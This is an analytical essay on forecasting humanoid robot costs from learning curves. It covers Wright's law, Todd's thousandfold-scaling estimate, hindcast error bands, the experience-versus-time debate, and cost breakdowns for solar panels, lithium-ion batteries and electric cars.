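# Forecasting humanoid robot costs and numbers from the learning curves of Chinese manufacturing

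## Learning curves and the case for applying them to humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is meant to work in places built for people. In the mid-2020s manufacturers made only thousands of them a year, at prices that few factories could justify, and much of the interest in them depends on how far those prices will fall. To estimate this, forecasters often point to solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which became far cheaper as China made more of them. The comparison relies on the learning curve, or Wright's law, which is the observation that a product's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

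### What the forecasts are about

Engineers do not agree on which robots count as humanoids. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) worked with a study group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The robots averaged 163 cm and 66 kg, and some walked while others rolled on a wheeled base. The group chose not to define "humanoid" because requiring any single feature, such as legs or a head, would make the category too narrow, while accepting "any human-like feature" would include almost everything.

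Estimates of how many humanoids were made in 2025 also differ. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, puts Chinese output at 12,800, about 90% of the total, which implies about 14,000 worldwide. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate 16,000 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI.

The term "embodied AI" covers more than humanoid robots. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes it as AI-powered hardware that senses its surroundings, makes decisions, acts on the physical world and learns from the result. Drones, four-legged robots and self-driving cars can all qualify. Some humanoids barely do, such as one that only sits at a reception desk and waves at visitors. In China the term also names an industrial sector. *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), a notice on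 the Chinese government's website, reports that the 2025 Government Work Report, the yearly statement of official priorities, listed embodied AI among the industries of the future, with quantum technology and 6G. Money or sales that officials count as embodied AI therefore include much more than humanoids.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) describes the aim of humanoids as one robot that can do many tasks in surroundings that already suit the human body, at a time when most rich countries are short of workers. Demand for these robots depends heavily on their price. MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese broker Guotai Securities that if a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and a factory wants its money back in two years, it can pay at most 160,000 yuan for a humanoid that replaces the worker. Chinese industrial humanoids averaged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, so the price would have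 to fall by roughly half to two thirds, even if the robot could do the worker's job.

### Wright's law

The law takes its name from Theodore Paul Wright, an aerospace engineer who in 1936 published a study of aircraft costs. In its usual form it is

c(x) = c0 · (x/x0)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, and c(x) is the unit cost when cumulative production is x. Today's cumulative production and unit cost are x0 and c0. The positive exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b ≈ 0.32.

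Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope −b, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) starts from that form to estimate b from past data. For solar panels, Our World in Data's *Learning curves* records a price of $106 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed about 579,000 megawatts. Installed capacity doubled 20.9 times between those years, which gives a b of 0.39 and a learning rate of about 24%. (Our World in Data gets 19.3% from the same two points because it mistakenly uses the proportional price change per doubling, 0.31, in place of b.) Published studies of solar find an average learning rate of about 20%, and most forecasters use that figure.

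The difference between cumulative and yearly production matters when applying the formula. Cumulative production, which can only rise, stands for accumulated experience. Yearly production can stall or shrink, and it is closer to a measure of scale, the savings from running a bigger factory.

The other distinction is between price and unit cost. Price is what the buyer pays, unit cost is what the maker spends on each unit, and the gap is the maker's gross margin. Wright's law concerns cost, but most of the public data, including the solar figures above, are prices. Price and cost can move differently for years. Suppose a firm spends $15,000 on a robot and sells it for $25,000. If competitors force the price down to $16,000, the price falls by 36% while the unit cost stays the same. This is a concern for humanoids because MERICS describes many Chinese makers as locked in a price war and burning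 money.

### Todd's estimate, step by step

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), made a short calculation that later writers have picked up; Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, an essay on growth driven by automated factories, refers readers to it for estimates. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from a humanoid that costs about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 units made each year. He then supposes that production rises a thousandfold, to 10 million a year. Since 2^10 = 1,024, that is ten doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling leaves 80% of the cost, so

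0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 0.11

and $100,000 × 0.107 comes to about $10,700. Todd rounds to $10,000, which he notes is roughly what a car costs to make.

The calculation uses yearly output, but Wright's law uses cumulative output. Often this makes little difference. If output doubles every year, cumulative output stays at about twice the latest year's output throughout the boom, so both measures rise a thousandfold together. When growth slows, however, cumulative output grows faster than yearly output. If the industry reached 10 million robots a year, having made 20 million in total, and then held output flat for a decade, cumulative output would rise to 120 million. That is another 2.6 doublings, which under Wright's law would cut cost by a further 44%, while Todd's measure would show no change in cost.

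Todd's estimate is lower still, at $1,000, or $2,000 after allowing for the difficulty of fine motor parts. Todd bases these figures on materials rather than the learning curve, reasoning that a humanoid needs about a tenth of what goes into a car. The learning curve would reach a similar level, about $2,500, if output grew to a billion robots a year, which is also Todd's guess at how many robots people would want.

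Several readers thought the comparison with cars was too generous. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter objected that humanoids contain far more parts that need machine time, and another that a robot running around the clock would wear out far faster than a family car. Todd accepted a factor of two for harder processing and replied that his estimates were only accurate to within an order of magnitude.

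### What the estimate has to assume

The final cost is proportional to the starting cost, and $100,000 is a rough estimate. MERICS lists the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, at about €11,650 and the Atlas, from the American firm Boston Dynamics, at €120,000 or more. Ten doublings would bring the G1's price down to about €1,250 and the Atlas's to about €13,000. These are prices, not costs, and the two machines differ greatly in ability, so neither is obviously the right c0. The starting volume matters much less. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months, would put 2024 output closer to 4,000 than to Todd's 10,000. Starting from 4,000 lowers the final cost by only about a quarter.

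The slope matters a great deal. Todd takes 20% as a reasonable middle value and cites a range of 5% to 40% across industries. Over ten doublings that range covers nearly everything from a luxury car to a phone:

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Cost after ten doublings, from $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | $59,900 |
| 10% | 0.15 | $34,900 |
| 15% | 0.23 | $19,700 |
| 20% | 0.32 | $10,700 |
| 30% | 0.51 | $2,800 |
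| 40% | 0.74 | $600 |

At a 10% learning rate, reaching $10,000 would take almost 22 doublings of output. Starting from 10,000 units a year, that means making about 38 billion robots a year, several for every person alive. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the rate is 10% or 20% therefore doesn't know whether humanoids will ever cost $10,000. Tests on other technologies show that forecasts have sizeable errors even when the learning rate is well measured.

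A learning curve also needs a consistent unit. A watt of solar capacity meant the same in 2019 as in 1976, so the price per watt makes a clean series, but the design of a humanoid can change. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the units that move a robot's joints) in each hand. They estimate that if enough of the industry moved to hands that complex, the number of precision reducers, or joint gearboxes, per robot could triple or more. A manufacturer that had made a million robots with simple grippers would have learned only part of what it needs to make those hands. Hands could also become simpler. Denain and Rivière note that better software has let robots do precise work with plain grippers.

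Finally, costs keep falling along the learning curve only if someone buys the robots at each price. Our World in Data describes a loop in which lower prices bring in new buyers, whose orders add to cumulative production and lower the price again. The loop can start only if some buyers will pay today's price. Solar panels and computers found such buyers in small niches that would pay a great deal. Most humanoids sold so far have gone to research and marketing, according to Denain and Rivière, and it is unclear how much growth such buyers can support. MERICS judges that costs must at least halve before humanoids make commercial sense in China. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, halving them takes 3.1 doublings, which would bring cumulative production to between eight and nine times today's level. Someone has to buy those robots before they make commercial sense,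 and governments are an obvious candidate.

### Why China is at the centre of the comparison

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, makes one of the more forceful versions of the argument in *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. It holds that China has already won batteries and solar through scale, is well on its way to winning electric cars, and will do the same in robots, with each unit built pushing the cost down. RethinkX, a think tank that promotes the benefits of technological disruption, argues in *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) that robot costs are falling for the same reasons that solar and battery costs fell, and that robots will speed the fall by building other robots. MERICS is much more cautious about what the machines can do, but it also sees a likeness to electric cars, where one strong Western firm faced many state-backed Chinese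 rivals who first learned to build cheaply and then to build well. Wang Xingxing, who runs Unitree, says that "robotics is where EVs were a decade ago".

The argument focuses on China because it makes most of the world's humanoids, and its electric-car industry already produces batteries, cameras and laser sensors that go into them. According to IFR, a main element of Chinese strategy is a supply chain for key components that can grow with demand. SemiAnalysis estimates that a standard robot arm, which is simpler than a humanoid, costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China.

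Cheap parts and nearby suppliers lower c0, the cost at which the curve begins. State-backed manufacturing, meaning production supported by subsidies, cheap credit, public purchasing or government funds, can raise x by paying for robots that private buyers would not yet want. Neither raises b, so a country can start at a lower cost and move along the curve sooner while learning at the same rate per doubling as everyone else. The evidence for a large b in robots still comes mostly from solar panels, batteries and cars, which people remember because they went well. Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

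Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that competition between Chinese provinces over electric cars produced a world-leading industry but also enormous waste and overcapacity, and they see the same risk in embodied AI. Overcapacity makes prices a less reliable guide to costs, because it pushes prices down whether or not costs have fallen.

### Cost at a given volume, and the volume itself

A learning curve predicts cost from cumulative production, but it doesn't predict production itself. When Lafond and colleagues test cost forecasts against historical data, they use the actual later values of cumulative production and check only the cost prediction. Future production of humanoids is unknown, so a forecaster has to estimate it as well.

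With Todd's starting point and a 20% learning rate, a million robots a year corresponds to about $23,000 each, and ten million to about $11,000. The formula doesn't give a date for either. If output doubled every six months, as Denain and Rivière estimate it did between 2022 and 2025, the thousandfold rise would take five years. If output doubled every year, it would take ten. At 30% growth a year, a pace that Todd says even many large companies have sustained, it would take 26. Lafond and colleagues show that when cumulative production grows at a constant rate, Wright's law becomes indistinguishable from a cost that falls by a fixed percentage every year, so a confident date for the $10,000 robot always depends on an implicit growth rate.

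Forecasters estimate the growth rate in different ways. Todd works from the tonnage of the world's car factories. Denain and Rivière look at wartime production surges, the time it takes to build a factory and the supply of parts such as reducers. These growth estimates could be right even if the cost forecast is wrong, and vice versa.

The two forecasts depend on each other, since a cheaper robot finds more buyers. This also makes past data harder to interpret. Lafond and colleagues point out that where demand responds strongly to price, falling costs will raise production, so a chart of the two cannot by itself show which caused the other. For humanoids, demand also depends on usefulness. A $10,000 robot that cannot do a worker's job may sell too few units for production to reach the volume at which the curve puts its cost at $10,000.

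## Tests of learning curves across many technologies

Learning curves often fit past costs well, but they would not necessarily have predicted those costs in advance. Researchers test this by hindcasting. For example, given a cost record from 1970 to 2000, they fit the curve to the data through 1980, forecast the later years, and measure the error as the gap between forecast and actual cost. They then move the cut-off to 1981 and repeat, so a single long record yields many errors, some for forecasts one year ahead and some for twenty.

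### Wright's law against its rivals

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran this test on 62 technologies, among them memory chips, aluminium, solar panels and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas. The main rival to Wright's law was Moore's law. The name comes from computer chips, but in this literature it means that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage every year, however much or little its makers produce:

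c(t) = c0 · e^(−μt)

Here t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of decline. Another formula made cost depend on yearly output alone, which implies that all savings come from economies of scale. The remaining three were variants or combinations of these.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues scored each forecast by the square root of its logarithmic error. The score started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each further year ahead, which means that a typical forecast missed by about 9% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of nearly 3 after twenty. Some technologies, such as beer, were much easier to forecast than others. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters much less than how predictable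 the product is.

The formula based on yearly output did slightly worse than the others at short range, so cumulative production must carry some information that yearly output lacks. Nagy and colleagues still conclude that economies of scale account for much of what makes costs predictable, which is mildly reassuring for Todd's estimate, since it uses yearly output. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it. When records are short and noisy, an extra parameter mostly fits the noise, and the same could easily happen with an elaborate model of humanoid costs.

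### The width of the error band

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong a particular forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a downward drift, tested the idea on 53 technologies, and found that after suitable scaling the errors of very different products followed the same distribution. Lafond and colleagues then did the same for Wright's law with 51 technologies. Their basic model describes yearly changes:

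log c(t) − log c(t−1) = −b · [log x(t) − log x(t−1)] + η(t)

As before, c is unit cost, x is cumulative production and b is the learning exponent. The new term η(t) is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because the noise enters the yearly change, if a shortage of parts pushes cost 10% above the curve, the next year's fall starts from that higher level.

If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, the variance of the error in log cost is

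σ² · (h + h²/m)

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term, h, is the noise still to come. The second, h²/m, arises because the forecaster has estimated the slope from a limited record, and any mistake in the slope grows with distance. A longer record shrinks only the second term, so even a perfect estimate of b leaves a band that widens with the square root of h.

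Lafond and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. The errors were about as large as the theory predicted. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though its forecasts used actual future production.

The noise level σ in their data ranges from 0.016 for carbon black, an industrial pigment, to 0.38 for memory chips, with a median of 0.068. Solar panels have a σ of 0.145, higher than most. The table applies the formula at solar's noise level and gives the 95% band as a factor, so 2 means between half and double the central forecast.

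| Yearly cost figures in the record | One year ahead | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 11 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 41 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Lafond and colleagues also found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes the true bands somewhat wider than these.

Forecasters have about three yearly figures for humanoids, which give two yearly changes (m = 2). That is too few to estimate the noise, σ, reliably. Fitting the slope uses up one degree of freedom, and with only one left, a 95% band would have to extend 12.7 standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of the usual 1.96. Forecasters therefore have to take σ from other products and assume that humanoids resemble them.

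Suppose the three figures gave a 20% learning rate and cumulative production then doubled every year for ten years. A $100,000 robot would then cost $10,700. If cumulative production had also doubled every year in the past, and costs were as noisy as solar's, the forecast range would run from about $1,200 to $97,000. Humanoid output has grown faster than that. If cumulative production quadrupled each year over the period the figures cover, they would span more doublings and give a more precise learning rate. The more general version of the formula, which allows growth to change, then gives a range of $2,800 to $41,000 with solar's noise and $5,700 to $20,100 with the median noise level.

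Even these narrower bands leave out a good deal of uncertainty, because they are calculated as if future production were known and the three figures were costs of one unchanging product.

The formula also assumes that the slope stays constant, but wind power shows how it can change. In the newest test of this kind, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split the costs of solar and wind power into components for more than 60 countries. The cost of solar panels and the cost of installing them both fell by about 12% a year. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, did not fall. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls ever more slowly towards a floor of around $35 per megawatt-hour. When they withheld the latest years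 and forecast them, their forecasts matched the actual data within statistical error.

A humanoid's cost could have a similar floor. If a fifth of the $100,000 never got cheaper and the rest fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the robot would cost about $28,600 after ten doublings, compared with $10,700 if the whole cost fell at that rate.

### Experience or the passage of time

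Wright's law and Moore's law perform almost equally well because they are indistinguishable when cumulative production grows at a steady rate, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. The exponent b in Wright's law then equals the yearly rate of cost decline divided by the yearly rate of growth in cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues calculated b and this ratio separately for each of their technologies and found that they nearly matched. Swings in yearly output do little to distinguish the two laws because adding up many years of output smooths them out.

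Estimated learning rates can look odd for products whose production grows slowly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of isopropyl alcohol fell by about 4% a year while cumulative production grew by about 2%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of about 1.7, or a learning rate of nearly 70% per doubling. But the data cover only nine years, and production would take thirty to double at that pace. Better chemistry and cheaper energy may have lowered the cost over time, but the learning curve attributes the whole decline to experience.

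The economist William Nordhaus turned this worry into a formal criticism in 2014. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model. It has two equations, one for cost and one for demand:

c = c0 · x^(−b) · e^(−at)

Q = D0 · c^(−ε) · e^(dt)

Cost falls with experience, at the true exponent b, and also with time, at a rate a that has nothing to do with how many units the industry has made. Yearly sales, Q, grow at a rate d for outside reasons, such as rising incomes, and they also rise when the product gets cheaper. The elasticity ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and c0 and D0 are starting levels. A forecaster who ignores the time trend and fits a plain learning curve to data from this world will measure an exponent of

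(a + bd) / (d + aε)

This equals b only if a is zero. If there is no learning from production (b = 0), cost falls 5% a year for outside reasons, demand grows 10% a year on its own, and a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%, then production grows about 15% a year. The measured exponent is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, which is a learning rate of 21%. This is almost exactly the figure that most forecasters use for humanoids, even though production caused none of the fall in cost.

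The criticism has little effect on a business-as-usual forecast, but it matters when growth in production changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar installation slows down, as it eventually must, solar electricity in 2050 will cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour under Wright's law, against about $8 under Moore's law. They regard the best method as an open question. The criticism matters even more to a government that plans to buy robots to make them cheap, because if costs fall with time rather than with production, the purchases won't bring the price down any sooner.

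### Evidence from wartime production

Separating the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time requires a case in which buyers did not respond to price and output did not grow smoothly. US weapons production in the Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. The armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them at the front, and orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling.

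Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer gathered three sets of data. One holds monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft. Another pairs an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The last holds price indices for War Department contracts. They estimated the effect of cumulative production with and without a time trend. Their exponents convert into these learning rates:

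| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally. This answers Nordhaus in part: production seems to lower costs when demand comes from outside, but a plain learning curve overstates the effect. The highest rate comes from labour hours, which leave out materials and machinery, and from aircraft, the product on which Wright based the law. Across the broader range of products in the unit-cost data, the rate with a time trend is only 4%. The contract-price estimate is weaker evidence because it is not statistically significant when the time trend is included.

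Earlier studies of single wartime products had found less evidence of learning. One found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped improving when production slowed, which suggests that scale rather than accumulated experience had driven the gains. Another attributed most of the improvement in building Liberty cargo ships to extra machinery. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer say the Boeing result does not hold across their larger dataset. But they could not measure research spending, and they had to estimate how much of each product firms had made before the war. When they used other plausible estimates of that earlier output, they often attributed a larger share of the improvement to time, though never more than about 70%.

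For robots, the split between experience and time matters most if production grows quickly. From roughly 1976 to 2016, the price of solar panels fell about 12% a year, with a learning exponent of 0.38, or about 23% per doubling of cumulative production. If experience explained all of that decline, ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 product to about $7,000, however long they took. If experience explained half and time the other half, the price would fall to about $15,000 if the doublings took ten years and about $20,000 if they took five. Nobody has shown that the decline in solar prices splits this way, let alone that humanoid prices would, but the arithmetic suggests that rushing production would lower costs by less than a learning curve implies.

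Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, and the Air Force sent finished aircraft to separate centres for changes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that this makes their results less applicable to products that go through successive designs, as humanoids do. They also found that the effect of experience varied widely between products. They advise checking a product's own history before relying on this effect, but humanoids have very little history to check.

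### Products missing from the databases

All the hindcasts have a survivorship bias that better statistics cannot fix, because the data come mostly from products that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures and a constant unit of measurement, which excluded any machine that sold for four years and then disappeared. Lafond and colleagues later narrowed the sample further, starting with 53 technologies that had improved significantly and dropping the electric range because its production was not growing.

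They expect a strong bias in their sample because the series come from published learning-curve studies, and they call the early estimates of 20% per doubling "almost surely symptoms of a sample bias". Todd's range of 5% to 40% has a similar origin. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) traces the same range to a 1984 survey of published learning rates. It adds that minerals and fossil fuels have exponents close to zero over the long run.

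Cost records in other fields have the same problem. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, a 2021 paper on public investment, collected cost and benefit figures for 2,062 projects and warns that badly run projects are probably underrepresented because their owners often do not release the data. Firms have the same motive to withhold cost data on products that never became cheap.

A hindcast therefore measures how well a curve predicts the cost of a product that kept selling and improving for a decade or so, but not the chance that a new product will do so. This omission hardly mattered for solar panels in 2010, since they already had more than thirty years of falling prices behind them. For humanoids, whether they will keep selling and improving may be the larger uncertainty, and the error bands above do not include it.

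Learning curves can underestimate how fast costs fall for products that succeed. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which expert judgement and formulas based on Wright's and Moore's laws all tended to predict slower cost falls than occurred. A forecaster could reasonably extend the cost range downwards for a humanoid that finds a mass market, and assign a separate probability to it never finding one. The databases can't be used to estimate that probability, because even the shortest series in Lafond and colleagues' data covers eight years, so products that failed sooner are missing.

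## How solar panels, batteries and electric cars became cheap

Researchers have worked out in some detail why solar panels and lithium-ion batteries became cheap. The comparison with humanoids is only as good as the chance that the same causes could make robots cheaper.

### The cost records

The cost of manufacturing solar panels fell by 96% between 1980 and 2012, from $29.07 per watt to $1.08 in 2015 dollars, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). In 2001 it was $4.08. The learning rate for solar is 20% to 24%.

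The price of lithium-ion cells has fallen by about 97% since they went on sale in 1991 (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021, *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*). The newest figures are for battery packs, which combine many cells in one casing. The energy research firm BloombergNEF has tracked pack prices since 2010, and the 2026 average in its latest survey is $117 per kilowatt-hour (Kothari, 2026, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). That is 92% below the 2010 level after inflation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*), which implies a 2010 price of about $1,460 in today's money.

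Estimates of the battery learning rate vary widely. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) found rates from 14% to 30% in earlier studies. Simple projections from those studies' price data give dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour. Ziegler and Trancik's own estimates depend on how they define a unit. In the published version, the rates are 20% for all types of cell and 24% for cylindrical ones if only stored energy counts, and 27% and 31% if storing the same energy in less space also counts as an improvement.

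### Dividing the decline into causes

Learning curves do not look inside the product. Kavlak and colleagues did, starting from a formula for what a module costs to make. Simplified, it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts × yield)

with the costs and watts counted per wafer, the thin slice of silicon that becomes one solar cell. Yield is the fraction of output that passes inspection. The cost of silicon depends on the wafer's area and thickness, the amount lost in sawing, and the price of polysilicon, the purified raw material. Other materials include glass, frames and metal pastes. Factory costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation, and Kavlak and colleagues assumed that doubling the size of a factory lowers them by 17% per module.

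They then filled in the formula for 1980, 2001 and 2012. Dividing the fall in cost among the variables is harder, because the variables multiply one another. A thinner wafer saves more money when silicon is expensive, for example, so its contribution depends on what else has changed. Kavlak and colleagues deal with this by giving each part of the cost a typical value for the period, its logarithmic mean:

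M = (C1 − C2) / (ln C1 − ln C2)

Here C1 and C2 are the cost of that part at the start and the end. If a change in one variable divides a part of the cost by f, it saves M · ln f on that part. The savings from all the variables, added over all the parts, equal the total fall in cost.

Module efficiency, for example, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. This is the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, so the increase divided every part of the cost per watt by 1.625. The cost of silicon fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt over the same years, so its M is $3.48. M is $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for factory costs. The three values add up to $12.33, and multiplying this by ln 1.625 gives a saving from efficiency of about $6.00 per watt, or 24% of the total fall of $24.99.

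For the whole period from 1980 to 2012 the results are:

| Variable | 1980 | 2012 | Share of the cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 15.2% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials per unit area (1980 = 100) | 100 | 15 | 21% |
| Polysilicon price per kg | $126 | $26 | 16% |
| Silicon used per unit area, including waste (1980 = 100) | 100 | 16 | 14% |
| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% |
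| Factory output per year | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 11% |
| Yield | 75% | 95% | 7% |

A residual change in factory costs offset about 4% of the decline. No single variable dominated, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this may be why solar costs fell so steadily. Larger factories contributed 8% of the fall before 2001 and 36% afterwards.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to one standard battery cell, the 18650, a cylinder slightly larger than an AA battery. They estimated that the cost of a typical cell fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000 to about $210 in 2010–2015. Fitting more charge into the same space contributed 38% of the drop, the largest share. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the cell's positive electrode, contributed 18%, and lower factory and other non-material costs contributed 14%.

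Both studies then sorted the changes by the kind of activity that caused them. Research and development covers changes that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. Economies of scale come from larger factories and bulk buying. Learning on the line covers small improvements that a factory makes during routine production.

| Source of the decline | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
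|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning on the line | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 14% |

Dividing the cost declines among causes involves judgement. Kavlak and colleagues attribute larger wafers to research, although routine practice may have helped, and Ziegler and colleagues split the fall in cathode prices equally between research, scale and outside causes such as metal markets. When Ziegler and colleagues tried more extreme assignments, research nearly always remained the largest cause and scale the second largest. The estimate for scale is less certain than the one for research, because the contribution from factory size and other non-material costs could be from 1% to 26%.

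Experience on the production line, which the phrase "learning curve" suggests, explains very little of the fall in costs in either case. Cumulative production predicted costs well because research and factory size grew along with it, and they grew partly because governments enlarged the market. A humanoid maker that built many more robots without improving its designs or enlarging its factories would have much less reason to expect a 20% learning rate.

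Ziegler and colleagues suggest that learning on the line was small partly because machines do most of the work in a battery factory. Workers built wartime aircraft largely by hand, and the labour hours per aircraft fell much faster with experience. Humanoid assembly may offer more room for such learning than battery production does, at least until robot makers automate it, though this learning would lower only the labour part of the cost.

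### Shortages, metal prices and selling below cost

The breakdown makes solar's cost curve look smoother than it was, because it compares 2001 directly with 2012. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers relied mainly on silicon wafers that the chip industry had rejected. Their demand for polysilicon overtook the chip industry's around 2006, and polysilicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008, until producers had built more capacity. Kavlak and colleagues start before the surge and finish after it, so they attribute only 3% of the cost decline between 2001 and 2012 to the price of silicon. An earlier study that started in 2005 gave silicon a larger role.

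Humanoid makers could face a similar shortage. A young industry can buy parts that suppliers already make for larger customers, and benefits from the scale those customers paid for. Once it becomes the largest buyer, suppliers must build factories for it, and prices may rise for some years before they fall again.

In 2022 the average battery pack price rose 7% after inflation, to $151 per kilowatt-hour, the first increase since BloombergNEF's series began. pv Europe's *Battery pack prices rise for first time since 2010* (2022) attributes the rise to more expensive raw materials and components and to general inflation. A year earlier BloombergNEF had expected that the average could drop below $100 by 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Average battery pack prices to drop below US$100/kWh by 2024* (2021), but the lowest average so far is $108, in 2025.

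Battery pack prices rose again in 2026, by 5%. In *Global storage battery pack prices rise 23%*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lu (2026) reports that demand for grid storage exceeded expectations, some cells ran short and raw materials became more expensive. China also cut its tax rebate on battery exports and introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries. Packs for stationary storage rose 23%, to $89, while packs for electric cars rose only 2%, to $104. The average price was $88 in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, where tariffs and local production raised costs.

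These setbacks need not last. The price of lithium carbonate, the main lithium raw material, has since fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, and BloombergNEF expects pack prices to fall in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its research on battery supply chains, told Kothari that policy and shifts in supply typically aren't enough to change the trajectory over five or ten years. But a forecast of the price in a particular year can be wrong by a lot. The problem also grows as a product matures, because materials become a larger share of the remaining cost. In solar modules, materials other than silicon rose from 32% of the cost in 1980 to 51% in 2012.

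Overcapacity distorts prices in the opposite direction, by pushing them down. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that prices fell 8% in a year when battery metals became more expensive. It attributes the fall to an excess of cell factories, intense competition and a continuing switch to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper battery chemistry. The switch lowers manufacturers' costs, but price cuts that come from overcapacity can disappear when weaker firms close. Chinese solar firms built so much capacity ahead of demand that by 2024 several of the largest, including LONGi, were selling at a loss.

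Shrinking profit margins can make a manufacturer's learning rate look higher than it is. Suppose its unit cost starts at $100 and falls 15% with each doubling of cumulative production. At first it charges 25% more than its cost, but five doublings later, in a price war, it charges 10% less than its cost. Its price has fallen from $125 to about $40, which implies a learning rate of about 20%.

The battery record may contain a similar distortion. Ziegler and colleagues put the average cell price in 1995–2000 at $2,140 per kilowatt-hour, more than two and a half times their estimate of the cost. By 2010–2015 the price had fallen 88% to $260, and the cost had fallen 74% to $210. They advise caution because much of their early cost data dates from close to 2000, when the price had already fallen to about $990. The price fall from 2000 onwards matches the 74% fall in cost.

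### The electric car

Of the three products, the electric car is the most like a humanoid, because both are assembled machines with motors, gears, sensors, wiring and a structure that has to withstand movement. But much of the fall in the car's cost came from its battery.

At average pack prices, a 60 kWh car battery would have cost about $88,000 in 2010 and about $7,000 in 2026. The high early price is one reason the first models had much smaller batteries. If, for illustration, the rest of the car cost $20,000 in both years, the cost of the whole car would have fallen by 75%, from $108,000 to $27,000, without any saving on the body, motors, seats or assembly.

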